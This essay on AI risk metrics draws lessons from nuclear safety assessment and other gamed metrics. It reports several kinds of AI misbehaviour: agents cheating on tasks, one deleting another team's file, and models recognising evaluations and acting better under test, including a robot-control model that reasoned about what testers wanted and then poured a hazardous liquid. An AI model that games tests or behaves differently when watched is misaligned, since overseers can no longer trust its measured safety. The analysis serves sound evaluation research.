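Apostolakis had advised the NRC on reactor safety and strongly supported the method. The article doesn't count the dangers that assessments missed, but it lists things they handle badly or not at all, including software failures, design errors and mistakes that make an accident worse. The successes are still real, and none depended on getting the total risk right. Engineers could see that vapour would collect in the airlock without knowing whether the chance of an explosion was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

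### Finding, comparing and certifying

Regulators and companies use risk numbers to find weak points, to compare options and to certify that a limit is met. Gaming and false precision do the most damage to certification. Suppose a plant has three kinds of accident and its CDF must be below 10 in 100,000 reactor-years:

| CDF per 100,000 reactor-years | True figure | Everything halved | Only pipe breaks halved |
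|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss of power | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fires | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Meets the limit? | No | Yes | Yes |

If the operator halves every figure, only the answer about the limit is wrong. An engineer can still see that pipe breaks are the biggest problem, and that preventing half of them would do more good than preventing half of the power failures.

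If the operator halves only the figure for pipe breaks, the table is misleading for all three purposes, because loss of power now looks like the bigger problem. But an operator has a reason to do this only if it needs a total below 10, not if it just wants to know what to repair.

False precision has a similar effect. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three, it would still make sense to investigate pipe breaks first, and the engineer could move on to the power supply if pipe breaks turned out to be a minor problem. But if the reported total is 9, the true total could be anywhere from 3 to 27, so the reported total can't show that the plant meets a limit of 10.

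Comparisons are safest within one model, and Stirling's 63 studies show how they can go wrong when the figures come from different models. Parties can also game a comparison as much as a limit if they compete on it, for example when developers want buyers to choose their project.

The history of the Reactor Safety Study fits this division. The study stated that it made "no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks", but its summary called those risks "comparatively small", and its comparisons with other dangers encouraged people to treat the study as proof of safety. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the summary but let staff keep using the probabilities to compare designs. In Wellock's account, PRA became more useful once nobody expected it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

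Something similar may have happened when American operators examined their own plants for the NRC in the following decades. The agency asked them to report "vulnerabilities" but did not define the word. According to *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996), operators reported vulnerabilities at only 20 percent of plants, yet most operators listed possible safety improvements. They may have been avoiding an alarming label, or they may have sincerely reserved it for serious faults. Either way, a regulator would have learned more from the lists of improvements than from the number of vulnerabilities.

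PRA's success at finding weak points is therefore poor evidence that it can certify safety. Apostolakis observes that an industry usually starts by acting on the new dangers an assessment reveals, and only later uses the results to relax requirements that seem to add little. American nuclear regulation took about a quarter of a century to reach the second stage. Operators have more reason to game the assessment at that stage, because relaxing a requirement often saves them money and finding a new danger rarely does. Apostolakis argues that independent experts should review every assessment and that regulators should never rely on it alone.

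Even for certification, a gamed number has some value, because people usually push it in a known direction. If an operator that wants a low CDF still reports one above the limit, the true figure is probably above the limit too, and the regulator can act on that. A figure below the limit is much weaker evidence. In Gujarat, the few particle readings that auditors reported above the legal limit were probably real violations, but the pollution board could conclude very little from the many reported below it.

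## The numbers proposed for AI risk

Four kinds of number could become a summary risk metric for AI. The easiest to measure tend to be the least directly related to harm.

| Candidate | What it measures | What it leaves out | Who uses it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The arithmetic needed to train a model | What the model can do, and who uses it | EU lawmakers |
| Capability threshold | Whether a model can do something dangerous | Whether anyone would use it for that, and with what result | Developers |
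| Misbehaviour rate | How often a model breaks the rules in tests | How much damage each breach would do | Developers and outside testers |
| Expected harm | The average yearly damage that a model adds | Any harm that nobody has modelled | Mainly researchers |

### Training compute and harm definitions in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has stricter duties. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need

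6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

which is just below the line. A fifth more text would take it over.

A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, earlier than any other candidate metric. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk and proposes using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

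Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define those methods.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risks by the size of the harm, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Neither definition includes a numerical probability, so a developer cannot use it to work out how much risk is too much. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, but each developer writes its own framework.

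### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill at which a developer promises to add safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks.

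Anterola and colleagues show why the difference matters, using two models released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework did not require whatever precautions the company took with Mythos Preview, the more capable model.

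The risk from a model's skill also depends on who can use the model, how many criminals want to use it, and how well their targets defend themselves. The same model does far more harm if anyone can download it than if only the developer's staff can use it.

Some thresholds are so loosely worded that even the developer cannot apply them with confidence. Anthropic said this in April 2026 about its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It added that many existing models already gave "significant help" under a very literal reading of its higher threshold.

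The most exact thresholds concern AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI's applies if a model brings a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for all developers of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. They chose to measure speed rather than harm because they did not think anyone could yet model how faster AI research would lead to damage.

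Developers rarely state how much risk they will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found none that expressed a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Either definition alone is compatible with accepting a yearly chance of such a disaster of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Under American aviation rules, by contrast, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

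SaferAI, the research organisation that wrote the review, also develops methods for quantifying AI risk, so its scoring criteria favour numbers. But anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

### How often models misbehave in tests

In December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. The score is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

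A gap that wide helps someone choose between the two models. But the score counts every cheat equally. Suppose one model cheats in 4 percent of runs, always by skipping a tedious check, and another cheats in 1 percent, always by deleting other people's work. The second model has the better score but may do more damage.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study of 22 models on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, in which cheating accounted for 37.1 percent of the exercises the models passed. One earlier audit of Cybench found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs, and another found it in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. These audits counted different things, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold. In the new study, strict instructions not to cheat cut the rate across all attempts from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. A model's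 cheating rate therefore means little unless the instructions and tasks are also known.

Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt to get forbidden help with chemical weapons succeeds. The figure is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Someone determined would not stop after one attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be

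1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 51%

for the first model and about 95 percent for the second. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may block the user long before the fiftieth. Still, a small rate per attempt can go with a large risk, and the benchmark cannot show how many people would try or whether the answers would help them.

### Expected harm in six steps

An estimate of expected harm has to include all these missing pieces. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed method, which SaferAI developed mainly on cyberattacks. The figures in the example below are invented.

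**The first step is to choose scenarios.** Analysts list types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations. Analysts then drop the implausible ones and keep a small set that represents what attackers do now and where AI would help them most. In the example, criminal gangs break into medium-sized companies and demand a ransom.

The second step is to break each scenario into four parts: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary stage, much as in a reactor's event tree.

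In the third step, analysts estimate the harm without AI from past attack rates and incident reports, and an expert reviews the result. To test whether one such reviewer was paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified 3 of 12 probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one person and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

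**In step 4, analysts choose indicators of what the AI can do.** These are mostly benchmarks, because experiments with human volunteers are expensive and soon out of date. A suitable benchmark contains realistic tasks that resemble a stage of the attack, and even the best models still fail many of those tasks. Analysts then rank the tasks by difficulty.

**Step 5: estimate how much the AI helps.** For each of about five tasks, experts estimate how likely the gang would be to get into the network if that were the hardest task an AI system could do reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten. Suppose their estimates are 20, 24, 30, 38 and 45 percent, from the easiest task to the hardest. If a new model's benchmark results show that the third task is its limit, analysts use 30 percent. They can use the same scale for later models.

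Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried having language models play five different cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts gave consistent answers for two similar benchmarks, but their estimates closely followed those of only one of two groups of human experts.

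**In step 6, the analysts combine the estimates.** A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges and calculates the added harm. It repeats this thousands of times. If the added harm is above $20 million in 900 of 10,000 rounds, the analysts report a 9 percent chance of exceeding that figure.

With single figures instead of ranges, the example looks like this:

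| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year (20 gangs) | 20 × 5 = 100 | 20 × 6 = 120 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then reaching the important files | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of then locking them | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $18 million |

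The added harm is

(120 × 3% × $5 million) − (100 × 2% × $5 million) = $8 million a year

The extra attacks alone would add $2 million, and the higher success rate alone would add $5 million. The remaining $1 million of the increase comes from the extra attacks also succeeding more often. If companies improved their defences enough to return the chance of a break-in to 20 percent, expected damage would fall from $18 million to $12 million.

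Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe the experts' uncertainty about averages, not the full spread of outcomes. The method therefore probably understates risks that come mostly from rare disasters. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful attacks cost $1 million and the other costs $401 million. The average is $5 million, but experts who had seen only ordinary attacks might estimate $1 million, and the estimated added harm would then be $1.6 million instead of $8 million.

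Their version also gives no probability to routes that nobody has drawn, and it ignores the likelihood that more gangs will attack when attacks work better. The scenarios needed so much detail that the team had to give up breadth, so the method doesn't produce a total for a model that a regulator could compare with a limit.

### A figure for cyberattacks but none for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks worldwide. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if it were open to the public through an ordinary paid interface. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would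 have through that interface.

The researchers assumed most of the inputs behind the $67.9 billion estimate. They also skipped the simulation in step 6 and assumed that AI would not help defenders. About 73 percent of the total comes from phishing, common malware and similar low-skill attacks, which they expect defensive AI to counter best. Without those attacks, the total would still be about $18 billion. They therefore claim only that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. This is only loosely comparable to the $1 billion in SB 53, because the law refers to a single incident and their figure covers a year of mostly small crimes.

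They propose requiring extra safeguards if a model completes the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget. This trigger does not use the dollar figure. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent would therefore have about a 40 percent chance of triggering the safeguards in ten attempts.

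For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number. Sophisticated biological attacks have hardly ever happened in modern times, so there is no data on the number of attempts, the chance of success or the number of casualties. Analysts can correct a wrong estimate for cyberattacks because those happen constantly.

AI models already score near the maximum on tests of planning, but nobody has a good test for the later, more physical stages. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so help with an easy stage makes little difference. If planning would succeed 80 percent of the time without AI, perfect help with planning would raise the overall chance by only a quarter. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation may be making the physical stages easier.

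Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory plans as people without it. The figure was 1.97 for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. Multiplying such a ratio by an unknown baseline would not have produced a meaningful estimate, so it was right to leave the number out.

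### Bands, tiers and scenarios

Assessors may be able to estimate a risk coarsely even where they can't give a point estimate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) borrows the framework of reactor analysis but asks assessors only for bands that span orders of magnitude. Engineers can calculate how often a power grid fails from the failure rates of its parts, but a neural network has no such parts, and an AI system can fail in ways its designers never thought of. Assessors therefore work through a structured list of the system's abilities, knowledge, tools and possible effects on society. They record the results in a report card that combines the estimates for all the risks they assessed.

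Reporting risk in bands avoids false precision but hides moderate changes. If a band ran from $1 million to $10 million, the $8 million in the worked example would get the same rating as $2 million. A regulator could use such ratings to separate serious risks from trivial ones, but not to tell whether a safeguard had halved a risk.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends basing tiers on expected harm where analysts can estimate it, as they probably can for cyberattacks. Where the error bars are unacceptably large, it recommends that developers describe a set of harmful scenarios and assign a system to a tier according to how much of a scenario has already come true.

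In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) object that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the events they apply to. They propose that one group invent detailed catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters price them. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, estimating their losses from hypothetical attacks. Repeating the exercise would leave fewer disasters unimagined, though nobody could tell how many remained.

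### Why sceptics distrust the estimates

Jackson and colleagues collected doubts about AI risk models at a workshop with 22 experts. Murray is a co-author, so these doubts don't come only from outsiders.

The participants' most basic worry was that no one can check the estimates against a real catastrophe, because none has happened. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources disagree widely about the damage. The harm that would occur without AI will also become harder to estimate, because attackers increasingly use AI and analysts cannot always tell when they have.

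Some participants doubted that more detail would help. If experts are guessing at every stage, splitting an attack into 20 stages instead of three may only give a false sense of accuracy. More detail also increases the number of possible links between quantities. Five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and most models treat every pair as independent.

The assumption that the stages of an attack are independent is doubtful for AI, since a model that is good at one stage is probably good at the others. If so, assuming independence makes the chance of completing every stage look too low, as it does for the chance that all of a reactor's pumps fail.

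Many estimates are probably lower bounds because they leave out some scenarios, just as a reactor's core damage frequency leaves out some accidents. Attack models are usually static, so they don't account for real defenders noticing an attack and responding.

Another problem with having language models pose as experts is that they would be judging the danger of systems built much like themselves, and a capable model might recognise what the questions were for. Some participants still wanted to test the idea, because few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to answer.

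As with reactors, these objections weaken estimates of total risk more than they weaken comparisons. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the damage but all rank the same safeguard first, a developer has good reason to start with that safeguard.

Researchers can also test parts of a model before any disaster happens. For example, an experiment that gives novice hackers access to an AI system can check the estimate for one stage of an attack. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such experiments. One of their models already predicts that extortion attacks per gang will rise substantially, by enough for security companies to notice, once AI systems master a benchmark called BountyBench. No rise would be strong evidence against the model, but a rise would be weaker evidence for it, because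 AI and criminals' habits are both changing quickly and the cause would be hard to identify.

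## Whether the same failures would affect an AI risk metric

AI has no agreed summary risk metric, so nobody can yet observe how developers would respond to one. The reason to expect trouble is an argument from other industries, and it has four premises:

1. Developers will choose many of the inputs.
2. Something costly will depend on the result.
3. The worst outcomes will be too rare to show whether the number was right.
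4. The people who check the number will depend on the developers.

If all four hold, a developer could understate its risk for years before anyone found out, and it could do so without meaning to. Each failure in the other industries has a likely counterpart in AI:

| Failure | Where it happened | Likely form in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model shopping | Banks' value-at-risk | Choosing the benchmark, the prompting effort or the run to report |
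| Inflated baseline | Forest carbon credits | A convenient estimate of the harm without AI |
| Omission | Reactor risk assessments | Scenarios that nobody has listed |
| Behaviour specific to the test | Volkswagen's diesel cars | A model that recognises an evaluation |
| Dependent checkers | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Evaluators who need the developer's permission |

### What developers can choose

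The clearest evidence for the first premise comes from a ranking of ability rather than risk. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. Users normally prefer a model with a lead of that size about 64 percent of the time. Part of such a gain can be real if one version is better than the others, but the researchers also submitted private versions of their own and found that a company could gain even from identical or nearly identical versions.

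A developer that wanted to show that its model was not dangerous would pick the lowest score instead. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards if a model completes a simulated cyberattack even once in ten attempts, and the model's true success rate is 10 percent. One batch of ten attempts has a 35 percent chance of containing no success. If the developer runs five batches and reports whichever it likes, the chance of having a clean one to report is

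1 − (1 − 0.9¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 88%

Someone who reads only the reported batch cannot tell that the other four exist. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on their own private tests, which makes it hard for others to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A developer can also get a low score by making little effort to draw out a model's abilities, since models often do better with good instructions and tools. Details of testing matter even when researchers have nothing to gain. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It found that questions chosen to suit one model could work hardly better than guessing on another, and that the source of the real conversations could change the models' ranking.

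Developers that write their own safety frameworks can also change the thresholds. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company replaced some simple threshold definitions with more detailed ones. Extra detail can make a threshold easier to check or easier to avoid, so this change alone isn't evidence of gaming.

There is some evidence that companies do not always rate their own risk as favourably as they could. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The change came after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, which might have made the old rating hard to defend, but a company that always chose the most favourable reading would probably have kept it.

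### One estimate with different inputs

The earlier example of ransom attacks shows how much a small choice can matter. AI raised the number of attacks from 100 to 120 a year and the share that succeeded from 2 to 3 percent, and each successful attack caused $5 million in harm. Suppose a regulator limits the added harm to $10 million a year.

| Change to the inputs | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Added harm | Within the limit? |
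|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $18 million | $8 million | Yes |
| 2.4% of attacks succeed without AI | $12 million | $18 million | $6 million | Yes |
| 3.4% of attacks succeed with AI | $10 million | $20.4 million | $10.4 million | No |
| Both changes | $12 million | $20.4 million | $8.4 million | Yes |

Raising the success rate without AI by a fifth cuts the added harm by a quarter. Raising the success rate with AI by about an eighth increases the added harm by 30 percent and puts the model over the limit. The added harm is this sensitive because, like a carbon credit, it is the difference between two larger numbers. The last row is the most worrying because it shows that a developer whose model tested badly could get back under the limit by arguing that criminals were already slightly more likely to succeed without AI. Few experts could say with confidence that this rate was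 2 percent rather than 2.4 percent.

A high baseline helps the developer here because the analysts estimate the success rate with AI separately. A low baseline would help if they assumed instead that AI raises existing harm by some percentage. Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion of added harm, based on a figure of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime. They treat the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. If a developer used the FBI's figure and everything else scaled with it, the added harm would fall to about $2.3 billion. Excluding low-skill attacks would reduce it to about $0.6 billion, below their $1 billion benchmark. A regulator therefore has to settle the method before it can tell whether a developer would want a higher or lower baseline.

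Choices like these can shape the result even when they look purely technical. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on the history of chemical regulation, describes how American agencies once reached very different risk estimates from the same studies because they used different default assumptions. It concludes that whoever sets the defaults controls the conclusions.

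As with reactors, omissions can only lower the estimate. If the analysts left out a kind of fraud that the model increased by $3 million a year, the true total would be $11 million instead of the estimated $8 million, and the model would be over the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a threshold may therefore require conservative assumptions and an upper bound.

### What a bad result costs

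The second premise is only partly true so far. California's fines are small for a large developer, so the commercial costs may matter more. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is skilled at cyberattacks, and the company accepts that its filters will keep blocking some harmless requests as a result. It lets only vetted customers use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. A lower estimate of the model's abilities would have let Anthropic serve more people with fewer interruptions.

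The company accepted these burdens, which is evidence that developers don't always game their results. But banks understated their risk mainly when they were short of capital, so developers' behavior while they set their own thresholds is weak evidence of how they would behave if a model's measured risk could prevent its release.

### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic already watches for a number that works much like a threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of its own development. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the company wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI.

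METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how fast the company's models were improving. It estimated that their scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

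The answer also depends on what counts. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the part due to AI is then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

which is below 2. The top of the confidence interval would give 2.44. Nobody could say from this evidence which side of the line the company was on.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version gave a firmer answer, stating that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated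 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This is false precision, since the company stated its uncertainty in the private version but left it out of the public one. It may not be gaming. That depends on whether the company would have announced a doubling as firmly if its estimate had been 2.03. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next models, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's risk decisions as "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of them are good, but objects to the decision that the research threshold still had not been reached.

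### Who checks the developers

METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models, so it had no fee to lose, but Anthropic could still withdraw its access. Anthropic could also remove confidential information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders now have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

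The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR has nevertheless published criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 report and found the evidence inadequate to support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The company had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since. The strongest version of the fourth premise, that the evaluator tells its client whatever it wants to hear, is therefore false.

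A weaker version of the problem remains. If a company can veto a review, the public may never learn about the worst ones. A company that expects a bad result can also refuse to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so the report provides little information about other developers.

Another weakness of reviewing a company's own report is the risk of "paper safety", in which a safety argument becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns of this danger in AI because developers tend to write such arguments after they have built the system. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, justify their choices throughout the design, and test flights are only one part of their safety argument.

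### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, and can then act differently, a problem none of the other industries has faced. Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests only because its engineers wrote software to do so.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

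Models also seem to recognise tests without being asked whether they are in one. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements inside a Claude model that found signs of this recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic found that the model internally treated the situation as a test, and that this affected a real choice, in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did not report how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

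That effect is what matters for a risk metric. If *a* is the share of tests that a model recognises, then

measured rate = *a* × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 40 percent of the tests, the measured rate is 6.4 percent. If its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but recognises 90 percent of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1.9 percent, although both models misbehave about 10 percent of the time in real use. Anyone who saw only the measured rates would think the newer model was much safer.

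The evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a behaviour benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but made little difference to Fable 5.1's (57 and 53 percent). The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have responded to the sentence as a hint about what its users wanted.

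*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that one open model acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected it was being tested, and in 39 percent of those in which it did not. The difference may be partly because an obvious danger makes a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one task that involved pouring a liquid, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a test, then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

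Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites research in which the size and direction of the effect differed between models. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that mentioning a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned a test, though they may notice one without mentioning it.

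So nobody knows how much to correct a measured rate, or in some cases whether to correct it up or down. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Developers could also make the problem worse by accident, because training a model until its test results improve may produce a model that behaves well or one that recognises tests. OpenAI found that training against covert behaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. If results improved because the model recognised tests, that would be metric gaming by the causal definition, even if nobody at the company knew about it.

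### Driverless cars, where people can count the harm

Driverless cars help show how much the third premise matters. The company that runs them still chooses much of the method and gains from a good result, but crashes are common enough to count. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports an analysis by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Waymo found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles.

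Chance could not explain a gap that large. If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles (an invented figure), they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, compared with about 194 for Waymo. A count of 194 varies randomly by about √194, or 14, so the true reduction would probably be between 79 and 85 percent.

The choice of comparison remains. An analyst has to decide whether the human drivers should include drunk ones, how closely their roads should match Waymo's, and how many minor crashes they failed to report. With the same 0.72 crashes per million miles for Waymo, different answers give:

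| Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 1 | 28% |

The human rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the whole benefit. The forest projects had no such margin, because most of them saved little forest compared with the errors in their baselines. A company whose cars were really only 10 percent safer than human drivers would have the same problem, and a small change in the comparison could decide whether its cars looked safer or more dangerous.

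Even 270 million miles are too few to estimate the rate of fatal crashes well. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, self-driving cars that were no safer would average 2.7 over that distance, and would have a 7 percent chance of having none.

Much of the harm from AI will be harder to count than car crashes. A crash report identifies the car. Cyberattacks happen constantly, but their victims usually cannot tell which AI model, if any, helped the attackers. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. There are no catastrophes to count, and near misses are poorly documented. The third premise is therefore true of the worst outcomes, only partly true of cyberattacks, and false of car crashes with injuries.

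### Outside testers, later tests and rivals

Anyone with access to a released AI model can test it again, which is an advantage over reactors. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, 30,000 runs have a 95 percent chance of revealing it, and a tester with enough money can run that many quickly. Repeated testing by outsiders is probably the best protection against a developer that reports only its most favourable run. But outsiders can't usually test a model that a company uses only internally, and more tests won't help if the model recognises them all as tests.

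Developers can also study how a model behaves in normal use after release, much as fuel meters in European cars measure normal driving. But the developer owns the records, and if it has let people download the model, it has few records and no way to take the model back.

It is less clear that competitors will keep each other honest. A company has good reason to publicise a fault in a rival's model, but much less reason to expose a practice it shares. Several large companies, for example, benefited from private testing on Chatbot Arena. Anterola and colleagues expect that if one company adopts a weaker threshold, the others will come under pressure to match it. Credit rating agencies matched each other's leniency in the same way.

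### Which remedies could work now

Several remedies from other industries need no new data about AI, while others depend on events or comparisons that do not exist.

| Remedy | Could it start now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the tests, prompts and number of runs in advance, and report every run | Yes | Only agreement on the rules |
| Publish ranges and a list of omitted scenarios | Yes | Only agreement on the rules |
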